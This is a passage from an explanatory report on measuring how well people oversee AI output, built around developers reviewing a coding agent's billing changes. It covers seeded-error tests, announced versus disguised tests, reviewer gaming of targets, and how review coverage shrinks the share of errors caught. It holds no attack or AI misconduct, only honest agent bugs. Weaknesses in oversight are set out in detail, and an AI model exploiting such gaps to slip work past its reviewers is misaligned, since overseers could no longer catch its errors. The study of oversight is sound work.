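Suppose a developer calculates the refund for 10 March herself, wrongly assumes that the month has 30 days and gets €62. She then sees that the program also gives €62 and approves it. Her judgment was independent, but comparing it with the program's result could not reveal a mistake she shared with the agent. A colleague would have found the error by reading the line that divides by 30 and asking about March, even without calculating a refund.

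Good RAIR and RSR values don't show that anyone examined the AI's reasoning either. The support worker could get both by keeping the answers she was sure of and adopting the AI's whenever she was guessing. This is sensible and may produce good decisions, but it depends on how well she can tell which of her own answers are reliable. If the company has promised that staff check the reasons for each refusal, the company also needs to ask her what was wrong with the recommendations she rejected.

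How much work a first answer adds depends on the task. Sánchez argues that checking a marked spot on an X-ray takes little effort, while checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. So for a diagnosis, asking for a first answer may add less work than it seems to, because a proper check would have required most of it anyway. Whether that work is worthwhile still depends on how much checking the company decided to expect.

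### Long documents and code

To give a complete first answer, the developer would have to write the refund feature herself before seeing the agent's version, and the company would lose most of the time it hoped to save. Her version would also differ from the agent's in nearly every line, even if both were correct, so the agreement fraction would be meaningless. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed these measures mainly for tasks with a fixed right answer, where people accept or reject the AI's advice, and have hardly explored what to use for generative AI.

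Researchers can sometimes split a long task into smaller decisions. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), some participants checked a factual claim through a series of intermediate steps, then saw the AI's answers to those steps beside their own. This lets researchers see at which step a person followed bad advice, as well as whether the final verdict was wrong.

The subscription company could do something similar by asking the developer a few short questions before it shows her the agent's code. For example, it might ask how much a customer who cancels on 10 March should get back. If she answers €63, then sees that the program returns €62 and still approves the change, she has given up a correct answer for a wrong one, and the company can include this case in her RSR. But she also learns from the question to check months with 31 days, which she might never have thought of, and the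 company learns nothing about errors that no question covers.

Hiding advice at random works better for code because nobody has to write the program twice. Developers still need to see the code they are reviewing, but the company can hide the agent's summary or an AI reviewer's comments from a random half of them. If the developers who don't see the summary catch more of the planted errors, the summary is probably drawing attention away from the code.

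## Testing which signs of effort go with caught errors

The subscription company could have several records for every change a developer reviews, such as how long she took, which files she opened and how confident she felt. To find out which of these go with catching errors, it can collect them during a test with seeded errors, then compare the changes where she caught the error with those where she missed it. If she spends nine minutes on both kinds, her review time doesn't indicate whether she is catching errors.

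The company should make this comparison for each person separately as well as for everyone together. Suppose one developer spends 14 minutes on every change and catches 8 of 10 planted errors, while another spends 6 minutes and catches 4 of 10. Neither developer spent longer on the errors she caught than on those she missed. Yet when their results are pooled, the average review time is 11.3 minutes for caught errors and 8 for missed ones, which could be mistaken for evidence that time helps. The slower developer may just know the billing code better, and making the faster one spend another eight minutes might not help her catch more errors.

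Only people who catch some errors and miss others can contribute to a within-person comparison. A developer who catches 60% of errors will have a mixed record 48% of the time if she receives two errors, and 91% of the time if she receives five.

### What happened to 71 silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) compared a wide range of signals in this way. The researchers asked 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, such as totalling gym members' bills or merging overlapping class times. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers had told them that the checks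 covered only basic functionality.

In the billing task, the silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, although cancellations are sensible to test. A charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

One silent-defect task had no usable result, which left 71. The researchers used participants' messages to the agent, their test code and the software logs to work out how far each review got:

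| Stage of the review | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent's code had a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| The participant examined a risk tied to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The participant produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

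Participants fixed two more defects outside this path, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly. That brought the total to 28 of 71 defects fixed, or 39%. Participants recognised another four but failed to fix them, so the catch rate was 32 of 71, or 45%.

Extra checking by itself was a poor sign of a good review, because nearly everyone did some. Of the 43 defects that nobody fixed, only 6 got through because the participant relied on the required checks alone. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its solution. In 5 cases, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another 5, they saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

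Examining a risk tied to the requirements was much more informative. Participants who did so fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases (65%), compared with 2 of 31 (6%) for the rest. A company can also score this measure on ordinary changes, because anyone with the specification can judge whether a developer tested one of its requirements. Scoring whether she produced evidence that revealed the defect requires knowing what the defect is.

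That judgement is somewhat subjective. A second researcher coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. A coder who knows how a case ended may also rate the tests of people who succeeded as more relevant. People who think of good tests may also be better programmers in other ways. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

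After participants saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% on the next three, but the share of cases with some extra checking stayed at about 92%. A company that only counted extra checks would have missed the improvement. Participants recognised 19 defects in the second round, up from 11. More of their checks also concerned the requirements, although this increase could be chance. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", so some of the improvement may have come from participants working out what kind of test it was.

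### What each signal was worth

After every task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the defect remained. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. In the second, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Only 1 participant in 12 fixed the defect in the class-times task, yet confidence there averaged 4.08, close to the overall average. Asking developers how confident they are would therefore reveal very little about whether they had caught a defect.

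Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more useful. They averaged 4.14 for defects participants fixed and 3.49 for defects they didn't fix. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other. Of these, 10 rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed, 4 gave both the same rating, and 1 gave the fixed one a lower rating.

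People's ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with their usual ratings. People rated themselves more thorough on tasks where they had spent longer or run more of their own tests than they usually did, but those who generally gave themselves high ratings had not clearly done more than those who gave low ones. So if a developer who normally answers 3 answers 5 today, she has probably checked more than usual, but a 5 from one developer can't be compared with a 3 from another. Even the first inference is uncertain, because finding a bug can itself make someone feel thorough.

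Time on task was 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. But fixing a defect takes time, because the participant has to ask for a repair or write one, then rerun the checks. If that took three minutes, more than half of the difference would have arisen after the participant found the defect. A company could reduce this distortion by comparing what reviewers had done by a fixed point, such as the third minute, and leaving out anyone who had found the defect by then.

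Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on defects they fixed and 43% on the others. Typing speed and cursor distance did not differ between the two. The extra time without typing fits the idea that good reviewers stop to read and think, though they may also have been waiting for the agent to finish a repair. The researchers tried 21 keyboard and cursor measures, so about one would differ by chance at the usual 5% level, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Time without typing would still be a poor basis for judging a single review. If it follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about a quarter of cases.

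Eye movements show why the comparison within a person matters. Across all participants, people made fewer fixations per minute on tasks where they fixed the defect (147, compared with 167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and not the other made about 7 more fixations per minute on the task they got right. A company relying on the pooled figures would have wrongly looked for fewer fixations. Heart and breathing measures from a watch didn't separate the groups, and mostly showed people becoming calmer during the session.

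Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. One success may plausibly be enough to restore people's trust, but this evidence is only suggestive. The 11 cases came from six people, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks, although the gap remained after an adjustment for difficulty. The paper also reports a 40% fix rate for all 35 cases, which would be 14 fixed defects, but the two counts add up to 13. If the extra fix belongs in the smaller group, participants fixed 2 of 11 there.

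### When there is nothing to repair

An experiment that only asks people for a verdict avoids the problem of repair time. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports such an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. They had to say whether the assertion was correct. On wrong assertions, programmers took 123 seconds on average when they spotted the error and 97 when they didn't, a difference of 27%. The difference was 86% in the study with the coding agent, and repairs may well explain much of that larger difference, though the tasks differed in other ways.

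Some of the extra 26 seconds may also have come after the programmer noticed the error. Ten other programmers described their reasoning aloud while judging 50 assertions. When they thought an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an example that would break it, and in most of these cases they were confirming a suspicion they already had.

The 86 programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and spotted 49% of the wrong ones. Counting the other 26% of correct assertions as false alarms gives a d′ of only about 0.6. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Only 10% noticed the error in an assertion about a function that lists the items two lists have in common. The assertion would have rejected valid results whenever an item appeared twice in the first list.

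An explanation could raise confidence without improving judgement. Some assertions came with a comment that left out one of the conditions in the code. Programmers who saw these incomplete comments were more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99), and less accurate than those who saw a complete one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a similar result from a security experiment, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

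### Reading what an agent did

Many agents display a trace, a record of the steps they took and the reasons they gave. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces from a web-search agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. People found the agent's ordinary trace long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the answer. The researchers then tried shorter summaries. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

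In the last study, the researchers linked such a list to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the linked display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the linked display and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference too small to mean much.

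Accuracy here combines catching wrong answers with accepting correct ones, and we can separate the two using the paper's averages for each type of answer. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's small advantage in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old one. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64, but this difference is based on only 11 missed errors in each condition and is barely statistically significant. The new display used green ticks to mark requirements that the agent had classed as met, even when the agent was wrong, which may have reassured people.

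The relationship between review time and catching errors also changed with the display. With the ordinary trace, people spent 19 seconds longer on errors they found than on errors they missed, but with the new display they spent 5 seconds less. Both differences are small, and the soft limit of five minutes reduces such differences. Still, a company that has learned how long a good review takes with one tool shouldn't apply that figure to the next.

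Other changes to oversight may also help people see more without helping them respond better. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The method had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on how well they corrected them.

### Attention checks

An attention check is a small error or question planted only to test whether someone is paying attention. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built attention checks into a tool that suggests the next line of code as a student types. Now and then the tool suggested a line that didn't fit what the student was doing, such as one that lowers a counter when the program needs to raise it. A student who accepted the line failed the check. The researchers hadn't told the 55 students about the checks.

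Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more checks (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match). Much of this correlation is built in, because students fail a check by accepting the bad line. A student who presses Tab for everything will fail every check and also have the highest acceptance rate. The company would learn more by comparing failures with the acceptance rate for good suggestions alone.

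Students who looked at suggestions for longer failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation was only −0.26, which is borderline significant with 55 students. A student may also look for longer because they are confused, and an expert may reject a bad line at a glance.

Passing the checks correlated only weakly (0.17) with writing a working program. This may be partly because students can fix a line after accepting it. Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks, perhaps because some of them accepted suggestions quickly and tested them afterwards. A student who accepts a wrong line, runs the program and then corrects the line fails the check even though she caught the error. The company should therefore record both whether the developer accepted the bad line and whether it is still there when she hands in the work.

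Attention checks can also be too easy. Kaufman and Murali dropped everyone who failed any of the three checks in their survey, and the 86 programmers who remained still missed half of the wrong assertions. Checks like these can identify people who aren't reading at all, but passing them is no evidence that someone can spot a subtle error.

### Asking people how critically they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes and 13% said they always do. These numbers are reassuring, but the study did not test whether respondents actually checked or what errors they caught.

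The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when an error is hard to spot. The €62 refund looked reasonable, so a developer with this habit would have accepted it and could still truthfully say that she checks anything odd. Others said they check when the topic matters, which is sensible but doesn't specify which topics they consider important.

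In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people who use it at work. People reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had more confidence in themselves. Trust may make people careless, or people may trust the AI most on tasks that need little thought, in which case they were right to think less. The survey didn't record whether the AI's output was correct, so its data can't settle which explanation is right. Lee and colleagues asked about actions such as verifying a source because people find it difficult to observe their own thinking. They also noted that someone who uses an AI's text unedited may have judged it carefully first.

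*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) compares self-reports with performance. The researchers developed a questionnaire of 13 items, such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". They gave it to 191 people who also judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false. The questionnaire score accounted for about 6% of the variation in how accurately people judged the statements. If both scores follow a normal curve, about 58% of the people in the top half on the questionnaire would also be in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The questionnaire might help a researcher compare large groups, but a company couldn't use it to decide whether a particular developer is a good reviewer. The score accounted for only 2% of the variation in how much people said they had verified during the task.

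People may check often and still be bad at it. University students surveyed in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) strongly endorsed verifying AI output but reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. A developer's answer about one kind of review also may not apply to another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that researchers know little about whether developers who are careful with an agent's code are just as careful when the agent asks for permission to act.

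### Written reasons and comprehension questions

A reviewer's reasons can show what she based her approval on. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their shorter summaries, participants who approved a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. An agent can follow a reasonable plan and still read the wrong price off a web page, so this reason doesn't support the answer. Giving it doesn't prove that the reviewer made a mistake, though, because participants in the last study gave similar reasons for correct judgements too.

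The programmers who thought aloud for Kaufman and Murali provide a rough test of whether reasons distinguish good judgements from bad ones. They relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong in 12 of their 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were mistaken, compared with 4 of the other 38. Ten people are too few to be conclusive, and programmers may fall back on intuition when an assertion is hard to judge. The subscription company could easily repeat the comparison by asking developers for one sentence after each decision in a seeded test. Someone who doesn't know which changes contain errors could then sort the sentences by whether they name a specific check. If developers catch far more errors when they name a check, the sentence is worth collecting in daily work.

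Comprehension questions test whether someone has understood what the agent did. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a display for agent traces. Eight people answered 93% of such questions correctly with this display, compared with 80% with an existing tool, and they took less time. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that another display similarly improved speed and accuracy on questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why.

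These results are more encouraging than those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants found no more errors with a better display. One likely reason is that a question tells people what to look for. Someone asked where an agent went wrong already knows that it did, while a reviewer at work has to suspect a problem before looking for it. High scores on comprehension questions therefore show that people can find and understand the evidence, which is necessary for a good review, but not that they would look for it unprompted.

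The questions are most useful for sorting missed errors by cause. Suppose the company's developers approve 20 planted changes that assume a 30-day month, and the company then asks each developer how many days the formula uses for March. If 15 of them answer "30", they probably read the line without seeing the problem, like the participants who misread revealing evidence in the coding-agent study. The company should then teach them which dates to test. If only 3 can answer, most of them never took in the formula, and the company should find out whether they lacked the time, the right screen or a reason to look.

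## When reviewers know they are being measured

A developer who suspects that the next billing change is a test will probably read it more carefully than usual. If she catches an error that she would have missed last week, her score will overstate how well she reviews the rest of the time. Setting a target causes a different problem. If her bonus depends on keeping every file open for five minutes, she can improve her record without checking more carefully by opening each file and answering email until the time is up. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim for it.

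The company can deal with reviewers' suspicion by hiding which changes are tests, but that doesn't help with a target, because people have to know about a target to work towards it.

### The same samples, announced and disguised

An examiner can measure how laboratories perform when they know they are being tested by sending them the same sample twice, once as an announced test and once disguised as ordinary work. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) did this in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, with up to 42 certified laboratories that measure lead in blood. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater. The laboratories missed these limits on 4.5% of the announced samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

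Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on announced samples, but that most of the differences are clinically insignificant. The second conclusion is a little too reassuring. In the first phase, 7 of 22 laboratories passed on announced samples but fell below the 80% pass mark on disguised ones, so a regulator who saw only the announced results would have cleared all seven.

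The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a pilot study that found a similar gap in testing for lead in dust and paint. Every laboratory in the study had passed an announced round. Their clients then slipped samples from the same batches into ordinary shipments, and about 11% of the results fell outside the limits for that round. The announced round included only one sample of each type per laboratory, so some laboratories may have passed by luck.

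Extra effort may not explain the whole gap. Some of the EPA's most extreme results came from laboratories that had reported invalid amounts, and a disguised sample tests the labelling and reporting as well as the chemistry. But laboratories treat known tests differently. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, though they normally analyse samples once. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that some stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments. Similarly, a developer could ask two colleagues to review a change she thinks is a test.

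Disguising a test well takes work. The forensic laboratory in Houston, Texas, has been sending its own analysts fake cases since 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that a separate quality division invents a suspect, picks a real street address, copies the police's packaging and enters the case into the police evidence system. By the end of 2018, the laboratory had completed 901 of these cases, and analysts had identified only 51 as tests, though they may have suspected others without saying so.

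### Airport officers and the familiar bag

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its airport screening officers by sending people through checkpoints with hidden fake weapons. For years, local TSA staff ran many of these tests on their own colleagues. When a contractor repeated them at 40 airports in 2015, the officers did worse. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office, TSA officials concluded that the local results had probably made the officers look better than they were.

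The TSA then sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* compared the two sets of results in 2019. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint officers caught a smaller share of the test items when headquarters teams carried them than when local testers did, and the gap was larger than the TSA's limit for trustworthy results. The rates are classified. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit.

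GAO auditors saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. An officer at another said colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. But recognition may not explain the whole gap. About 80 local teams assembled their own fake bombs and test bags, partly from items they bought themselves, so some of their tests may have been easier.

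The TSA also sent these figures to the White House's budget office as a measure of its officers' performance. The subscription company would have the same problem if team leaders planted the errors for their own teams and then reported the catch rates to a customer.

Officers can also come to recognise the weapon images that software projects onto X-rays of real bags. The TSA removes images that officers nearly always catch and replaces them with harder ones. But a high hit rate could mean that an image is easy or that officers remember it. To find out which, an airport could compare how often officers catch an image the first and fifth times it appears, then try a new image of similar difficulty. If they catch the old image 95% of the time and the new one 70%, the lower figure is the better guide to how often they would catch a real gun.

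### Estimating the gap

Pistillo and colleagues accept that the planted-flaw tests they propose for AI companies plausibly overstate real detection. The subscription company can estimate by how much if it compares detection rates for two sets of errors, matched in type and difficulty and planted at the same rate. Developers know a test is running when they review one set, but not when they review the other. Half the developers get the announced test first, in case the announcement keeps them alert for weeks afterwards.

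Suppose reviewers catch 85 of 100 errors in the announced test and 60 of 100 in the unannounced one. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 37 if the decisions are independent. The company should quote the 60% when it describes its ordinary review. The 85% is still useful because it shows what the same people can do when they are trying.

Even the 60% may be too high if developers recognised some of the planted changes as tests. After the test, the company can give them a list of the month's changes, both planted and ordinary, and ask which ones they had taken for tests. If they had recognised 20 of the 100 planted errors and caught all 20, they caught 40 of the other 80, or 50%. That figure may be too low, because the errors they recognised may also have been the easiest to see. The company should therefore report both figures.

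Developers talk to each other, so the first person to discover a planted error may alert the whole office. The TSA's inspectors test several checkpoints at the same time and leave the airport after one round, because they have found no reliable way to stop the news from spreading. They also discard results from officers who have already encountered the same test item, and write down their rules for discarding results before testing begins. The company could plant its errors across all teams in the same few days and reveal them only at the end.

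Results over several months can show whether developers have become better reviewers or have only learned to spot the planted errors. Suppose the company plants errors that assume every month has 30 days, and developers catch 60% of them in January and 90% in June. If they still catch only 60% of errors of a kind the company has never planted before, they have mostly learned to look for 30-day months. If they also catch 90% of these new errors, and reject no more correct changes than in January, their reviewing has improved.

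### Working to the target

Pressure for speed distorted reviews under Robodebt and, by Debby Day's account, at Cigna. There is less evidence about targets meant to encourage checking, so most of what follows is prediction.

A minimum viewing time is the easiest requirement to satisfy without checking the change, because the developer only has to wait. If the company requires five minutes for each change, we should expect many reviews to last just over five minutes, including reviews of changes that need one minute. Some developers might also stop at five minutes on changes that need 15, because they take the minimum to mean that five is enough.

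If the target is to open every relevant screen, a developer can click through them all in a few seconds. Clicks can be misleading even when people aren't trying to game the measure, as they were for some of the students on the simulated spacecraft. A target would probably add people who click with no intention of reading.

A developer who has to write a reason for each approval can ask a chatbot for one. The chatbot's reason might be more fluent and specific than her own, and it could describe a check that nobody made. People fill in required fields carelessly even without AI. TSA testers have to record whether an officer missed an item through a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to treat the procedure as important. The headquarters testers whom GAO interviewed chose one of these causes by default after ruling out the other two. The company could ask the developer to explain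 a few of her reasons in person, which is much harder if she hasn't looked at the code.

Accuracy targets can also leave a gap if they ignore "unsure" answers. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report on fake cases in which Houston's examiners had to say whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a known answer, or 43%. This was often reasonable, because the laboratory had made some of the evidence hard on purpose, and it counted these answers as satisfactory. Announced tests seldom include evidence that calls for an inconclusive answer, so they would show few of them. If the subscription company counts only wrong approvals and wrong rejections, a developer can get a perfect score by marking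 every difficult change "unsure" and passing it to a colleague. The company should count "unsure" answers separately and track what happens to those changes.

### An override quota that lets more errors through

Some managers might try to discourage rubber-stamping by requiring developers to override a certain share of changes. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 billing changes and 100 are wrong. Developers catch and repair 60 of the errors. They also rewrite 10 correct changes, and one rewrite in five introduces a new error. The company then sets a quota of 120 overrides.

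Finding another hidden error takes effort, but anyone can rewrite a few lines of correct code. The developers therefore meet the quota mostly by rewriting simple changes that were fine already. This takes time away from checking, so they now catch only 50 errors:

| | Before the quota | With the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught and repaired | 60 | 50 |
| Correct changes rewritten | 10 | 70 |
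| Override rate | 7% | 12% |
| Errors missed | 40 | 50 |
| Errors added by rewriting | 2 | 14 |
| Escape rate | 4.2% | 6.4% |

A manager might take the five-percentage-point rise in the override rate for more careful review, but the share of released changes that contain an error has gone up by half. Even if the developers had still caught 60 errors, they would have needed to rewrite 60 correct changes to reach the quota. Those rewrites would have added 12 errors and brought the escape rate to 5.2%.

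The quota is also impossible to meet honestly. Only 100 changes are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would have to override at least 20 correct ones. If the company later switches to an agent that gets 2% of changes wrong, she would have to override 100 correct ones. Planted errors make a better target, provided that the company also plants correct changes and counts how many of them developers reject.

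### Answering for a decision

Measuring reviewers can also improve their checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them and showed less automation bias. This effect makes an announced test misleading, but it could also improve everyday checking if people expected to answer for their ordinary decisions too.

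*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a way to create that expectation at AI companies. Auditors from outside the team would read a piece of research that AI helped produce, then meet the people responsible for it. Those people would have to show, without help from AI, that at least one of them understood each key aspect. If nobody understood one of these aspects, the auditors could hold up the work, and the team could appeal. The paper predicts that staff would understand more of what they approve if they knew they might face such a meeting. This is plausible, but the 1996 experiment is weak evidence for it, because it doesn't show whether people keep up the extra checking for months.

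More checking also doesn't guarantee better decisions, as the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues showed. The subscription company could test how accountability affects its own reviews by telling a random half of its developers that someone will ask them to explain one in every 20 approvals. It would then compare how many planted errors each half catches and how many correct changes each half rejects. If both numbers are higher for the developers who were told, they may only have become more suspicious.

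Blind tests may have a similar benefit. Parsons and colleagues suggest that using them occasionally could discourage laboratories from giving test samples special care. If any sample might be a test, a laboratory can protect its score only by handling all of them well. A company that always plants errors has less reason to worry that the tests make developers more careful, since that extra care becomes part of its ordinary review. But if it stops planting them, it can't keep quoting the catch rate it measured before.

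### What testing costs the staff

Being measured reduces reviewers' privacy and peace of mind, especially if the company logs every click or tracks their eyes. The most intrusive records aren't necessarily the most useful. Heart rate and breathing data were no help to Dissanayake and colleagues, so a company that recorded them every day would learn very little about its staff's reviews and give its staff a good reason to distrust it.

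Tests can also make people perform worse. TSA officers complained that parts of their annual skills test caused unnecessary anxiety that affected their performance. In 2015 the TSA split the test into quarterly parts and allowed up to two practice runs before the scored attempt on some tasks. Officials told GAO that pass rates improved. Less anxiety may have helped, but the practice would have helped too, and the TSA made both changes at once.

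The consequences of a bad result matter too. TSA officers have to retrain if they miss too many projected weapons in a month or fail a covert test. They can lose their jobs if they repeatedly fail the annual skills test, which they know they are taking. It makes sense not to fire people over hidden tests, because these usually give only a few results per person. A developer who catches 90% of errors on average has about an 8% chance of catching three or fewer out of five. If a company had 50 such developers and disciplined everyone who caught three or fewer, it would wrongly punish about four of them in every round.

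Disciplining developers for missing planted errors would probably spoil the measurements as well. A developer who finds one has good reason to warn her friends if missing it could cost them their bonuses. She might also reject anything doubtful to protect herself, which would raise her catch rate and slow everyone else down. The company can avoid some of this by telling staff from the start that it plants errors, what it records and who sees the results, while keeping the timing secret. It can use the early results to fix screens, deadlines and training. If a developer does badly, it can give her more test cases before drawing conclusions about her.

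## Measuring a whole review process, from what is reviewed to what gets through

A developer who catches most planted errors in a fair test may still make little difference to what the subscription company releases. She can catch errors only in the changes she sees, and the coding agent may write far more code than the developers have time to read. To learn how many errors reach customers, the company has to measure every step between the agent and the release.

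### How 60% becomes 11%

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 errors in a year. Coverage is 30%, so developers receive the changes that contain 300 of them, and the tool accepts the rest automatically. Developers examine the code containing 70% of those errors, detect 60% of the errors in the code they examine, and correct 90% of the ones they detect.

| Step | Rate | Errors remaining on the path to correction |
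|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an error | | 1,000 |
| The change reaches a developer | 30% | 300 |
| She examines the code | 70% | 210 |
| She detects the error | 60% | 126 |
| She corrects it before release | 90% | 113 |

The review removes 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90, or about 11%, of all errors, so 887 of every 1,000 get through. The 60% catch rate applies only to the 210 errors in code that someone examined. The company's written claim also covered changes that the tool accepted automatically, so the catch rate to compare with its 90% target is 126 in 1,000, or 12.6%.

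If developers detected every error in the code they examined, the review would remove 19% of all errors. Doubling coverage to 60% would remove 23%, even if developers got no better at spotting errors, but they would need time to read the extra changes.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calculates coverage by dividing the time reviewers have by the time a proper review of everything would take. If an agent writes 400 changes a day and each needs 12 minutes, a full review takes 80 hours. Ten developers who can each spare two hours have a quarter of that. Errors get through whether they leave three in four changes unread or spend three minutes on each.

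Organisations may not notice when this happens, because they see only the errors that someone finds. Suppose 10% of the 400 changes are wrong and developers catch 60% of those, so each day they find 24 errors and miss 16. A year later the agent writes 800 changes a day, and the rushed developers catch 30% of the errors. They still find 24 a day but now miss 56. Naito's model is theoretical, and its numbers don't come from measurements at a real institution, but Naito cites a study of patent examiners that gives it some support. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

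### When risky outputs get more attention

Multiplying the rates for each step gives the right answer only if each rate describes the errors that remain after the previous step. A company usually knows what share of its outputs reaches a reviewer, which can be very different from the share of its errors that does.

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 changes, 100 of them wrong, and an automatic scanner picks 300 for developers to read. If the scanner is good at spotting risky code, those 300 might include 80 of the 100 errors. The review then covers 30% of the outputs but 80% of the errors, and with the other rates unchanged it removes 30% of all errors instead of 11%. If developers instead read the short changes and let the tool accept the long ones, the 300 they read might contain only 10 of the errors, and the review would remove less than 4%.

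Detection rates can also differ between flagged and unflagged outputs, because scanners tend to flag errors that people also find easy to see. Suppose developers detect 60% of the errors in flagged changes but only 20% of those in the rest. If the company sent them all 1,000 changes, the share of errors removed would rise from 30% to about 33%, but developers would have more than three times as much to read. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers did worse on the commands that the classifier had missed.

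The company can avoid these problems by tracking a set of known errors, planted or natural. For each error, it records whether the change containing it reached a developer and whether she examined the code, detected the error and corrected it. The company can then directly measure the share of errors that survive to release and see where the others were stopped.

### Auditing what was released

An audit of the released work can find some of the natural errors that got through. The company draws a random sample from everything it released, including the changes that nobody read. The auditors shouldn't have reviewed those changes, and they should have more time than the reviewers had. They shouldn't know whether anyone reviewed a change or what the reviewer said, because an auditor who sees "approved, looks good" may check less carefully. Mixing in some rejected changes helps keep the auditors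 from guessing the reviewer's decision, and shows how many of the rejections were mistakes.

Suppose the company releases 10,000 changes in a year, and auditors find errors in 12 of a random 300. The escape rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%, so about 400 errors escaped that year. If developers found and corrected 600 errors in the same year, they caught about 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Because the sample is small, the catch rate could be anywhere from 47% to 72%. An audit like this measures the catch rate for the AI's own errors, which a test with planted errors can't do. But the estimate is less precise for the same amount of work, because most of the changes that auditors read are correct.

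Auditors miss errors too. If they found only 80% of the errors, the sample contained 15 instead of 12, and the true escape rate was 5%. The company therefore needs a way to estimate how many errors its auditors missed.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

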